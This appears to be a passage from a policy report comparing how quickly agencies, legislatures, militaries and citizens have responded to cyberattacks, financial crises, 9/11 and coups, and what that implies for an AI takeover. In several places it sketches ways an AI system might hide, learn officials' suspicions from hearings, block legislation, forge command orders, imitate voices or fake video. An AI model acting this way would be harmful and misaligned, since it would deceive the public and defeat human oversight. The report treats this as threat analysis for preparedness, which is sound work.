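CISA could order agencies to disconnect Orion within a day because Congress had years earlier given it the power to issue emergency directives. That power covered federal civilian agencies but not private phone companies. In the Salt Typhoon case, the government knew from the start who the hackers were but could not issue a similar order.

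Governments are slow to attribute attacks partly because wrongly accusing another state is dangerous. The delay seldom hampers the defence, since disconnecting an infected server works whoever infected it. An attack by an AI system could be different, because stopping it might require shutting down the system at its source, and the authorities would first need to know which system that was. If they blamed a foreign government, they might spend months preparing to respond to the wrong opponent.

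### How long intruders stay undetected

Security companies measure detection by dwell time, the number of days between an intrusion and its discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for intrusions that Mandiant, now part of Google, investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had infiltrated companies. Mandiant's overall median was 416 days in 2011.

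Much of the long-term improvement may come from an increase in ransomware, which lowers the median detection time because the gangs announce themselves when they demand payment. Similarly, Mandiant (2026) attributes the recent rise largely to the number of long intrusions it handled. The median can therefore change even if defenders' ability to find hackers stays the same.

The sample covers more than 500,000 hours of investigation, all from Mandiant's own cases. It includes only organisations that discovered a problem and called in a specialist, a service Mandiant sells. The figures leave out intrusions that nobody finds. The 122-day median is a better guide than 14 days to how long an AI system that was trying to hide would go undetected, and it is probably too low.

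In 2025 the victim's own staff found the first evidence of the intrusion in 52 per cent of Mandiant's cases, up from 43 per cent in 2024. In the other cases, the first evidence came from outside, for example from the police, a supplier or the attackers.

### How long known holes stay open

WannaCry exploited a flaw for which a fix already existed, and organisations are still slow to install such fixes. CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. The median organisation also had 50 per cent more of these flaws to fix.

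Verizon's report as a whole covers more than 31,000 incidents in 145 countries, using data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Its sample is broader than Mandiant's, but it omits incidents that nobody noticed or shared, and differences in reporting rules affect how often each industry appears. Verizon also sells security services.

Qualys, which sells patching tools, supplied some of the repair data. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses more than a billion of its records, each covering one copy of a flaw on a customer's system. Of the copies that customers had in 2025, 35 per cent were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27 per cent in 2024. About 9 per cent, or 47 million, had no prospect of being fixed soon. Yet the median time from finding a copy to closing it stayed at nine days.

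Qualys's figure of nine days and Verizon's of 43 days can both be right, because Qualys counts each copy separately, while Verizon's figure is for a full fix, which presumably means every affected machine in the organisation. An intruder may need only one machine that the staff missed, so the longer figure matters more for keeping a determined attacker out.

Abbasi argues that people are working as fast as before but have far more to do. The number of copies of the flaws grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. In 2025 customers fixed 30 per cent more copies ahead of CISA's listing than in 2024, but the total workload grew by 78 per cent. Some of that growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines or CISA adding more flaws to its list.

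Verizon's analysts suggest that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that depends on people to sort problems, schedule changes and approve them. Abbasi proposes letting software find and fix flaws automatically, and Qualys wants to sell software that does this. But an organisation that removes human approval to save nine days accepts some risk that a faulty update will cause the kind of damage an attacker would. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

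All these measurements also start late. CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has seen attackers use it. Kutscher estimates that attackers first exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before a fix is available. Even an organisation that installed every fix on the day of release would have been exposed for that week.

### What the legal deadlines measure

Governments have responded to slow and patchy information by setting reporting deadlines. The EU's NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services, and member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted reporting deadlines for public companies in July 2023, and the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will set them for critical infrastructure.

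| Rule | The clock starts when the organisation | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, and a month after that notice for a final report | The national response team or authority |
| US securities rule | Decides that an incident is material | Four business days | Investors and the public |
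| US critical-infrastructure rule (not yet in force) | Reasonably believes that a qualifying incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA |

The critical-infrastructure rule has been slow to arrive. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to concerns that grew after SolarWinds and the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. Until then, the government had relied on companies to volunteer information.

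CISA published a draft of its CIRCIA incident-reporting rule in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final version. Many comments on the draft asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. CISA also missed its own target of September 2026, and sent the final text to the White House on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026) reports that the review was still pending on 11 November and that the final provisions and effective date are unknown. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date, almost five years after Congress passed the law. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

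The SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rule is in force, but some financial industry groups want it removed. freewritings.law's *SIFMA and Other Industry Groups Petition SEC for Rescission of Cybersecurity Disclosure* (2025) describes a petition by five such groups. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* reports a newer objection from the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, which contends that AI lets attackers turn a public disclosure into a working attack at machine speed. This objection has some merit when the vulnerability is still unpatched, but it applies much less to confidential reports to a government agency.

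None of the three rules limits the time before discovery. In a typical espionage case from Mandiant's sample, an organisation that met a 72-hour deadline would report 125 days after the break-in. The 72 hours would make up about 2 per cent of that time. Under the securities rule, a company must first judge whether the incident is material. The rule, as quoted by CFO Dive, requires this "without unreasonable delay following discovery" but sets no number of days.

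A reporting deadline that starts when an organisation becomes aware of an attack, or believes one has happened, also gives it a reason to put off reaching that conclusion. In the summer of 2020 the Justice Department had an odd server and an unproven suspicion, which might not have been enough to require a 72-hour report even if such a rule had applied. Somebody had to compare that suspicion with others like it to recognise the campaign. CISA's new reporting form, introduced on 9 November 2026, may make such comparisons easier. Mascellino reports that victims use it to describe what the intruders did in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, so that analysts can connect incidents that would otherwise look separate. The form remains voluntary outside the federal government, though.

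The 7-1-7 target for outbreaks, by contrast, covers the time before detection. A similar target for cyberattacks would be harder to enforce, because victims often cannot tell when an intrusion began. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days in organisations that kept their logs for only 90 days, so the record of the break-in was gone before anyone looked for it.

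## How fast do legislatures and regulators act in a crisis?

Congress authorised a war three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but its law on reporting cyberattacks will take almost five years to come into effect. If officials already have the legal power to respond to a threat, the authorisation lag is only the time they take to decide. If they don't, it also includes the time needed to pass a law, which can be days or years.

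### Five laws passed in a hurry

On 12 September 2001 the White House sent congressional leaders a draft resolution authorising military force. Both chambers passed a version of it on 14 September, the Senate by 98 votes to 0 and the House by 420 to 1, and President George W. Bush signed it four days later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007), party leaders negotiated the wording directly with the White House, and no committee reported on it. The Senate also agreed to hold no more votes until the middle of the next week, so any change by the House would have delayed the resolution by several days.

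Congress still struck out a part of the draft that would have let the president use force, with no time limit, to "pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression", because leading legislators refused to accept it. American air strikes on Afghanistan began on 7 October, 19 days after Bush signed the final version.

The Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Senate Judiciary Committee chairman Patrick Leahy described the negotiations in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *The Uniting and Strengthening America Act of 2001* (2001). Attorney General John Ashcroft gave him the administration's proposals on 19 September. The Senate had already rejected some of the ideas in 1995, when it voted down wider emergency wiretaps and a very similar definition of domestic terrorism. Ashcroft, then a senator, voted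 against them.

The two sides settled several disputed points on 30 September, but the administration went back on the deal within two days. Senate leaders skipped committee revision of the bill to save time. The Senate passed its first version by 96 to 1 on 11 October, according to the Congressional Record, and the House passed a similar bill the next day. Congressional Digest's *Recent Action on the USA PATRIOT Act* (2005) gives the final votes as 357 to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. Bush signed the bill on 26 October, and most of the new powers took effect immediately. But Leahy pointed out that surveillance is useless if nobody can understand the recordings in time, and the FBI was advertising on national television for Arabic speakers.

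The 2008 bank rescue became law 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. Phillip Swagel, a former senior Treasury official, concedes that readers will find his account, *The Financial Crisis* (2009), defensive. Treasury staff had written down the main options in March 2008, when another investment bank, Bear Stearns, collapsed. Neel Kashkari, one of those staff, later described the plan as ten pages of concepts without details (McCormick, *Break the Glass*, 2023). The Treasury did not ask Congress for the powers that spring because it saw little chance of getting them. Swagel writes that Congress would act only when the treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could testify that the crisis had arrived, by which time it might be too late to prevent it.

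The Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion on 20 September 2008. House leaders sped up the bill by putting it into a pending measure on tax relief for members of the uniformed services, according to the Congressional Record's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008). The House rejected it on 29 September by 228 votes to 205. Two-thirds of Republicans and 95 Democrats voted against it. The S&P 500 fell 8.8 per cent that day, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008). Two days later the Senate passed a version that also extended expiring tax breaks, according to McEowen's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008*. The House passed that version on 3 October by 263 to 171. The market's fall and the tax breaks both came between the two House votes, so it is hard to say which changed more minds.

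The Dow Jones index fell 18 per cent in the week after the law passed, and the Treasury decided to buy shares in banks instead of bad mortgage assets. It did not need a second law, because Congress had let it buy any financial instrument it judged necessary for stability. A narrower law would have been out of date within days. The Treasury made the first payments, $115 billion to eight banks, on 28 October, 25 days after the signing, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2009).

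Britain's Coronavirus Act became law on 25 March 2020, six days after ministers introduced it. The bill ran to more than 300 pages, and officials could produce it quickly because they had already drafted one for an influenza pandemic. The Commons passed it without a formal vote because the government had a majority of 80 and the opposition supported the bill. Ministers had also promised MPs a vote every six months on keeping the powers. The lockdown relied on older public health law, but the new Act supported the scheme that paid the wages of furloughed workers, which employers could claim from 20 April.

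US Senate Republicans introduced the CARES Act, a $2.2 trillion economic relief package, on 19 March 2020. Democrats blocked it twice in procedural votes while they negotiated changes. The Senate passed it 96 to 0 on 25 March, and President Trump signed it two days later, two weeks after he declared a national emergency. Small businesses could apply for its loans as early as 3 April because the government ran them through an existing loan scheme.

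| Law | Text or scheme that already existed | Who could block it | Trigger to signature | Signature to first practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force resolution, 2001 | None before the attacks, White House draft a day later | Either chamber | 7 days | 19 days, to the first air strikes |
| Patriot Act, 2001 | Some proposals that the Senate had rejected in 1995 | Either chamber | 45 days | Same day for most powers |
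| Bank rescue, 2008 | Ten pages of options | Either chamber, and the House did so once | 18 days | 25 days, to the first payments |
| Coronavirus Act, 2020 | Draft influenza bill | In practice, nobody | 12 days from 13 March | 26 days, to the first wage claims |
| CARES Act, 2020 | Small-business loan scheme | Senate minority, which did so twice | 14 days from 13 March | 7 days, to the first loan applications |

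These counts understate how long legislatures took, because each starts when the danger was already public. The Coronavirus Act came 85 days after the notice from Wuhan. The Treasury had feared a banking collapse since at least March 2008, so more than six months passed before it was authorised to act. It knew roughly what it wanted to do throughout, but could not get permission until the damage was visible.

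### A law at ordinary speed

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021. The member states agreed on a common position in December 2022, the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, and the two sides reached a deal that December. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 1,198 days after the proposal.

The EU AI Act's duties apply in stages. Bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and the first rules for general-purpose models followed that August. The main duties on high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff, were due in August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Unless they are postponed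 again, the high-risk rules will take effect between six and a half and seven and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

The AI Act is a permanent set of rules for many industries in 27 countries, so it was bound to take longer than a short resolution on military force. The Dodd-Frank Act, the permanent reform of American financial regulation that followed the 2008 crisis, is a fairer comparison. It became law 22 months after Lehman failed, even though the public was angry and the danger was undisputed.

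Slowness also helped the AI Act in one respect. The original 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. When OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, legislators were still negotiating and could add some. If the EU had passed the original text in 45 days, it would have had to amend the law almost as soon as companies began to comply.

### What makes a legislature hurry

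Four things seem to separate the emergency laws from the ordinary one: an event everyone could see, agreement about who or what had caused it, a text or scheme to start from, and a clear majority. The bank rescue was weakest on agreement about the cause and on its majority. Many voters blamed the banks the law would help, and Swagel found it hard to explain why credit markets mattered to them. The rescue was also the only one of the five laws that a full chamber voted down.

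The response to the Oklahoma City bombing had nearly all of these advantages but still stalled. On 19 April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed a federal building and killed 168 people. Police arrested the bomber, Timothy McVeigh, on other charges that day, and federal agents identified him two days later. Congress had been considering an anti-terrorism bill since February. The Senate bypassed its committee, as Leahy recalled in 2001, and passed a bill in June by a large majority.

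The House then held up the bill for months. Conservatives and gun-rights groups distrusted the federal agents whose powers it would widen, and some Democrats opposed it on civil-liberties grounds. President Clinton signed a weaker version on 24 April 1996, 371 days after the bombing. Some of the same people took the opposite side in 2001. Senator Orrin Hatch, who had argued against expanding the wiretap laws in 1995, co-sponsored the bill that became the Patriot Act. The 2001 attacks killed many more people than the bombing, and the attackers were foreign.

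A visible event, a known culprit and a ready text can help build a majority, but a legislature cannot pass a law without one. An AI emergency might divide a legislature as the Oklahoma bill did, because some members would represent people who rely on the system or work for its developer. An AI system trying to stop a law could do so without winning a vote, by keeping its opponents from agreeing on a text.

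An emergency law also requires a public argument. To obtain the rescue, the treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve had to tell Congress that the economy was close to disaster, and Swagel believes that the alarm contributed to the collapse in spending that followed. In an AI takeover, such testimony would also warn the AI. A system still acting covertly could learn from a televised hearing what officials suspected and which powers they lacked, then act sooner.

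### Powers that officials already had

In September 2008, while the Treasury was asking Congress for a new law, officials acted under existing ones. On 16 September the Federal Reserve lent money to the insurer AIG, which would otherwise have failed that day. That week the Securities and Exchange Commission banned short selling, a way to bet on falling prices, in the shares of financial companies. Investors also withdrew about $200 billion in two weeks from money-market funds, which savers treat almost like bank accounts. On 19 September the Treasury guaranteed the funds, and no more of them failed. Officials took all these steps within four days of Lehman's collapse, but the first payments under the new law came 43 days after it.

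The government's existing powers were blunt, and it lacked others that it needed. Banks complained that the guarantee gave money market funds an unfair advantage. No law allowed the government to make a healthy bank accept public money, so the Treasury had to offer terms generous enough that banks would accept. When academics say the government should "force" someone to do something, Swagel advises them to name the section of the law that would permit it. The same advice applies to proposals that the government should force a company to shut down an AI system.

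Regulators can also be slow to use the powers they have. In July 2008 Congress gave a new housing regulator the power to take over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large mortgage companies, without consulting Congress. When outside advisers reported in August that both companies looked deeply insolvent, the regulator's examiners took some time to accept it. Swagel thinks they found it hard to admit that companies they had overseen for years had gone so wrong. The government took control on 7 September. An agency that had examined and approved an AI system might be just as reluctant to believe it was dangerous.

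Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, offer a general explanation. They argue that a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens the people who would normally veto them. Whether lasting change follows depends on four factors:

- whether people see the event as a crisis that calls for an exceptional response
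- whether somebody has authority that others accept
- whether laws, forums or procedures exist through which decisions can become action
- whether the main participants have reasons to keep the change afterwards

On the third factor, Chatham House concludes that crises "accelerate the use of these mechanisms, but rarely create them from scratch".

The paper tests this on three crises. In 2008 the main economies suffered at the same time, experts understood how the panic spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had staff and powers. WannaCry led Britain to centralise its response to cyberattacks but changed little internationally because no international body had jurisdiction. During COVID-19, governments disputed the origin of the virus, experts became political targets, and the WHO could not enforce anything. COVID-19 was the deadliest of the three crises, but the paper finds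 that it produced little or no lasting international machinery.

The researchers chose their three cases because they differed, and three cases cannot establish a rule. The paper also measures success by lasting reform, whereas in an AI takeover success would mean stopping the threat in time. Its claim that emergency powers bypassed the usual vetoes in 2008 is only partly true, since the House used its veto. But its main finding fits the sequence of events in September 2008, when the steps that relied on existing powers came first.

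Crises lead to new response institutions, such as Taiwan's epidemic command centre and the first computer emergency team, but these are usually ready only in time for the next crisis. A successful AI takeover would leave no next crisis for a new institution to handle, so governments could learn this way only from a smaller incident or a failed attempt.

Chatham House considers crises with contested origins among the least likely to produce cooperation. An AI attack could easily be one, because officials might suspect a fault, a criminal gang or a foreign state before the AI system itself. Chatham House also says that competition between the United States and China has already stalled talks on global AI governance, which leaves few international mechanisms that a crisis could speed up.

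### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, and his colleagues popularized the term in a 2011 book. Marchant argued that many laws assume technology stands still, and that the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them are becoming slower. The AI Act seems a good example of both problems, since its drafters did not foresee ChatGPT and its main duties have been delayed by 16 months.

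In her 2018 article *Does Technology Drive Law?*, Meg Leta Jones challenged the idea that technology develops on its own while the law tries to catch up. She argued that law and politics also shape which technologies people build and how they understand them, so the supposed race between law and technology is partly a story that lawyers tell.

The criticism fits part of the AI Act's history, because legislators chose to give companies years to prepare and in 2026 chose to give them more time. It fits less well when a threat develops within hours, because a delay does as much harm whether legislators chose it or could not avoid it. But where legislators chose the delay, they could choose a shorter one, for instance by passing bills that would let officials order an AI system to shut down.

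An old law can also cover a new problem if its wording is broad enough. In 2008 the Treasury backed its guarantee of money-market funds with a reserve that Congress had created in 1934 to stabilise the dollar, nearly four decades before the first money-market fund opened. Congress disliked this, and the rescue law it passed two weeks later barred the Treasury from using the reserve that way again. In March 2020, when investors were again leaving the funds, Congress had to suspend the ban in the CARES Act.

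## How fast do armed forces and state bodies answer a surprise attack or a coup?

Armed forces keep crews on alert so that they can respond within minutes. They rarely need a new law to act, but they do need a warning and an order. On 11 September 2001, American fighter pilots had almost no warning, and the order they needed never reached them.

### Too little warning, then slow orders

On 11 September 2001, hijackers seized four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. *We Have Some Planes*, the opening chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, reconstructs the response from tapes, logs and radar data. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controlled civilian flights, and NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command, guarded the airspace with fighters.

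| Flight | Hijackers take over | Controllers suspect a hijacking | Military hears | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:14 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46 |
| United 175 | 8:42 to 8:46 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03 |
| American 77 | 8:51 to 8:54 | By 9:21 | 9:34, but only that it was missing | 9:37 |
| United 93 | 9:28 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03 |

On September 11, 2001, the military had nine minutes' notice before the first hijacked plane hit its target, and no advance notice of the other three. Two fighters on alert at Otis air base, 153 miles from New York, took off 15 minutes after the call. At the speed they flew later that morning, they would have needed about 16 more minutes to reach Manhattan, or 31 in all. The first plane hit its target 33 minutes after the hijackers took over, so controllers would have had to call within about two minutes of the takeover for the fighters to arrive in time.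 They spent the first 11 minutes trying to contact the silent plane, which was normal because pilots sometimes lost radio contact for harmless reasons. United 175 hit the second tower at most 21 minutes after its hijacking. Even if the fighters already in the air had flown straight to New York, they would have arrived about six minutes too late.

Slow decisions mattered more for United 93. FAA headquarters knew of the hijacking by 9:34. Two minutes later the Cleveland control centre, which was tracking the plane, asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base. The FAA's national command centre replied that people much higher up had to decide. At 9:49 the command centre raised the question with headquarters, and an official there answered that everybody had just left the room. Nobody at headquarters asked the military for help with the flight.

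The order to shoot was also slow. At some time between 10:10 and 10:15, Vice President Dick Cheney, in a shelter under the White House, authorised fighters to engage. The order reached the north-eastern air defence sector at 10:31, and commanders there did not pass it to their pilots because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. The Commission estimates that if United 93 had not crashed, it would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, at least eight minutes before the order reached the sector.

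An institution's account of how fast it reacted can be badly wrong, even when its officials have tapes to check it against. NORAD officials insisted that they would have shot down United 93 on September 11, 2001. They testified in 2003 that they learned of the hijacking at 9:16, which would have given them 47 minutes to respond, but the hijackers had not attacked by then.

On 11 September 2001, FAA rules sent any request for fighters up to headquarters, across to the Pentagon and the defence secretary's office, and back down NORAD's chain of command. The rules were written for hijackers who would leave the plane visible on radar and would not want to crash it. The people who moved fastest ignored these rules. Boston's controllers phoned the air defence sector directly, and a NORAD general told the sector's commander to launch fighters and "get authorities later". Ben Sliney, who was running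 the FAA's command centre, ordered every aircraft in the country to land, which nobody had done before. About 4,500 planes landed safely.

Improvisation also led to mistakes. The sector launched fighters from Virginia to chase American 11, which had already crashed, and a generic flight plan sent them out over the ocean. At about 10:30 Cheney authorised an attack on an aircraft that seemed to be minutes from the White House. It was a medical helicopter, which may have survived only because his order had not reached the pilots.

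The quickest complete response on September 11, 2001 came from the passengers of United 93. They learned about the World Trade Center attacks from phone calls, voted on what to do and, without needing anyone's permission, attacked the hijackers at 9:57 a.m., 29 minutes after the takeover.

### A nuclear decision in minutes

According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), a missile fired from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half that. For the president to retaliate before the missiles land, officers have to detect and assess the launch, brief the president and send out the order within that time. CRS reports estimates that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, puts the time at two to three minutes at best. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening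 Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, describes a briefing as short as 30 seconds, after which the president may have to decide in six minutes or less.

The president would normally choose from plans that a military aide carries in a satchel, then prove his identity with a code, which takes seconds. No general or member of Congress can veto his order. The Pentagon war room would need a couple of minutes to send it. Underground launch crews would compare the order's codes with those in their safes and finish their checklist in little more than a minute. On Blair's figures, up to 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order.

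On 9/11 the order to shoot took at least 16 minutes to get from the White House to the air defence sector, and it went no further. A nuclear order would travel faster because officials decided long ago who gives it, what it can contain and how crews recognise it. They also built sensors to detect a nuclear attack, but the procedure would help little against a kind of attack nobody had foreseen.

No president has had to use the procedure under attack. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents, emergency calls often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes only the president and the head of Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces, were on the line.

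Blair argues that the process pushes a president towards launching, possibly on a false alarm. American systems produced several false alarms during the Cold War. He would scrap the missiles in silos, which an attacker could destroy on the ground, and rely on submarines, which can wait for months. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019), a study that Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues would keep the option of a prompt launch because it helps to deter an attack. But they agree with Blair that a president has less reason to hurry if forces and communications can survive a first strike. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that nothing obliges a president to launch on warning.

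Governments can therefore gain time by making it safer to wait, as well as by deciding faster. Gruetzemacher's manual shutdown switches for power plants would give them more time against an AI system in the same way.

### Three coups that failed

A coup is the closest human precedent for an AI takeover, because a small group tries to seize a state before anyone can organise against it.

On 18 August 1991 a group of Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. According to the National Security Archive, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, led the group, and Gorbachev refused to cooperate. The group made its public announcement at 6:30 the next morning, according to Russian Life (2016). It also sent tanks into Moscow.

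The KGB's Alpha commando unit had surrounded the home of Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic. But the plotters never gave the order to detain him, BreakingNews.ie reports, so he drove to his headquarters in the Russian parliament building. He told reporters that Russia would not carry out the plotters' orders, and at 1 p.m. he climbed onto a tank outside, according to RFE/RL's chronology. Crowds gathered to protect the building.

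The plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup planned to storm the Russian parliament building on the night of 20 August. The Moscow Times (2019) attributes the failure of the attack largely to commanders who refused their orders, and The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet August Coup still resonates 20 years later* names the KGB's Alpha unit among those who refused. Tanks began to leave at 8 a.m. on 21 August, about 50 hours after the coup was announced. Soldiers could not refuse to attack before they were ordered to, and Alexander Yakovlev, a former adviser to Gorbachev, thought that the troops probably had no order to shoot when Yeltsin climbed the tank, according to a television transcript in the CIA's *Review of Soviet Coup Events*. The plotters' hesitation gave everyone else two days to choose a side.

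Prosecutors say that the plotters of Turkey's 2016 coup attempt rented a house in Ankara as a headquarters in November 2015, eight months before they acted. *The Night That Shook a Nation* (Kilford, 2018) describes how the attempt failed. At 2:20 p.m. on 15 July 2016, a major, Osman Karaca, arrived by taxi at the national intelligence agency and said that a coup was coming. He had good reason to avoid his superiors. In 1957 another Turkish officer had reported a plot up the chain of command, and a military judge jailed him and acquitted the eight officers on trial with him. All eight took part in the successful coup of 1960.

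The agency took two hours to believe Karaca. At about 6:30 p.m. its head, Hakan Fidan, was with Hulusi Akar, the chief of the armed forces. They did not warn President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan or the prime minister, in case it was a false alarm. Hürriyet Daily News' *Intelligence failure in the coup attempt?* quotes security sources who said nobody wanted to disturb the president's holiday with unconfirmed information. Erdoğan later said he heard at about 8 p.m., but Kilford puts Fidan's call at 10 p.m.

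But Akar did ground military aircraft. The plotters realised they had been exposed and began at 9:21 p.m. instead of 3 a.m. Kilford considers the early start the main reason they failed. People were still awake, soldiers got stuck in Friday-night traffic, and officers who might have joined waited to see who would win. Akar's order, like Taiwan's checks on planes from Wuhan, was a modest precaution he could take before he was sure.

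Plotters seized Akar, but he refused to lead them. Erdoğan spoke to the nation at 12:26 a.m. by video call on a phone that a CNN Türk presenter held up to the studio camera. He asked people to go out into the streets, and mosques across the country repeated the appeal. According to AP's *How Turkey's failed coup unfolded, hour by hour*, soldiers holding a bridge in Istanbul surrendered at 6:30 a.m. About 250 people died, not counting the plotters.

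In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol tried to seize power by declaring martial law on television on 3 December 2024, at 10:23 p.m. according to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*. The opposition called an emergency session of parliament 17 minutes later. DW reports that members fought their way past police and soldiers while staff barricaded the chamber. At 1:03 a.m., according to Ahram Online's *24 hours of chaos*, all 190 members present voted to end martial law. Soldiers began to leave soon afterwards, and at 4:29 a.m. Yoon agreed to lift martial law.

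Parliament voted to end martial law 160 minutes after it was declared, far faster than Congress passed any of the emergency laws. The members had no text to negotiate, because the constitution already let a majority of parliament do this. They needed 151 of the 300 members in the room. If the soldiers had locked the doors half an hour earlier, the vote might have been impossible.

### The Capitol and Crimea

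On 6 January 2021 supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his election defeat. They broke through the outer barriers at 12:53 p.m. At 1:49 the chief of the Capitol Police, Steven Sund, phoned William Walker, who commanded the National Guard in Washington, and asked for immediate help.

Walker had troops a few minutes' drive away, but the day before, the Army secretary had barred him from sending even his quick-reaction force without approval. Senior officers also worried about how soldiers at the Capitol would look. The acting defence secretary activated the whole Washington Guard at 3:04, but Walker told senators he did not get permission to move until 5:08. His troops arrived 12 minutes later, when police had already cleared most of the building. The House committee that investigated found no evidence of a deliberate delay and blamed miscommunication.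 Walker said he would have sent his troops at once if he had been free to decide.

When Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, outside governments also had to work out who was attacking. On 27 February armed men without insignia seized the regional parliament and, soon after, other key sites. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called them local self-defence forces and did not admit until April that Russian soldiers had taken part. Western governments were cautious at first, but by 2 March the US secretary of state was publicly accusing Russia of invasion. The first American and European sanctions on individuals came on 17 March, 18 days after the parliament was seized, and Putin signed the annexation treaty the next day. The disguise accounts for only about three of those 18 days. Governments spent most of the rest agreeing on a response, and none of them was willing to fight for Crimea.

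| Delay | Soviet Union, 1991 | Turkey, 2016 | South Korea, 2024 | US Capitol, 2021 | Crimea, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Overnight | About 8 months from renting the house | None | None | Hours |
| Recognition | 6.5 hours, to Yeltsin's speech | 8 hours 45 minutes, to the prime minister's statement on television | 17 minutes | 56 minutes, to Sund's call | About 3 days |
| Authorisation | None needed | 1 hour 21 minutes, to Erdoğan's appeal | 2 hours 23 minutes, to the vote | 3 hours 19 minutes | 15 days, to sanctions |
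| Execution | 43 hours, until tanks left | About 6 hours, to the surrender on the bridge | 3 hours 26 minutes | 12 minutes | Russia kept Crimea |

### What stopped the plotters, and whether it would stop an AI system

About half of the coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded, so these three failed coups make resistance look easier than it is. Still, the plotters in all three needed many people to obey them, and too few did. South Korea's Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon in April 2025, credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

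An AI system that worked through human soldiers or officials would depend on obedience too, though one that controlled robotic forces might not. People can refuse an order only if they suspect something is wrong with it. The Turkish plotters sent their orders through the armed forces' own message system. General Ümit Dündar, who commanded the First Army in Istanbul, doubted the orders and tried to phone his superiors. When he could not reach them, he said on television that the high command was not behind the coup. An AI system that had broken into such a network could send orders that looked just as official, and it might imitate a superior's voice when a general called to check them.

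Nuclear launch crews assume that an order comes from the president if the codes match, and Blair warns that hackers might fake a president's commands. Officials made this system fast by removing nearly everyone who could refuse an order, but the coups failed largely because people could refuse. A government that automates its response to AI to save minutes would also have to choose between speed and keeping people who can refuse.

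Officials who opposed the coups could also still talk to the public. The Turkish plotters took over the state broadcaster but never controlled the country's phone and internet networks (The Intercept, 2016). A cyber-led takeover would probably begin with those networks. In 2016 a shaky picture on a phone convinced viewers that Erdoğan was free, but software can now fake such a picture, so a president might struggle to prove that his was real. Older methods, such as Yeltsin speaking to people in person and mosques using loudspeakers, are harder to imitate from a distance.

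When plotters took over his operations centre in Ankara, the Turkish air force commander, Abidin Ünal, told officers to ignore its orders and had a colonel cut off its electricity, computers and telephones. Loyal officers at a second centre, in Eskişehir, took over. Authorities could cut off an AI system in the same way if it was running only in a building they knew of and they could manage without that building's equipment.

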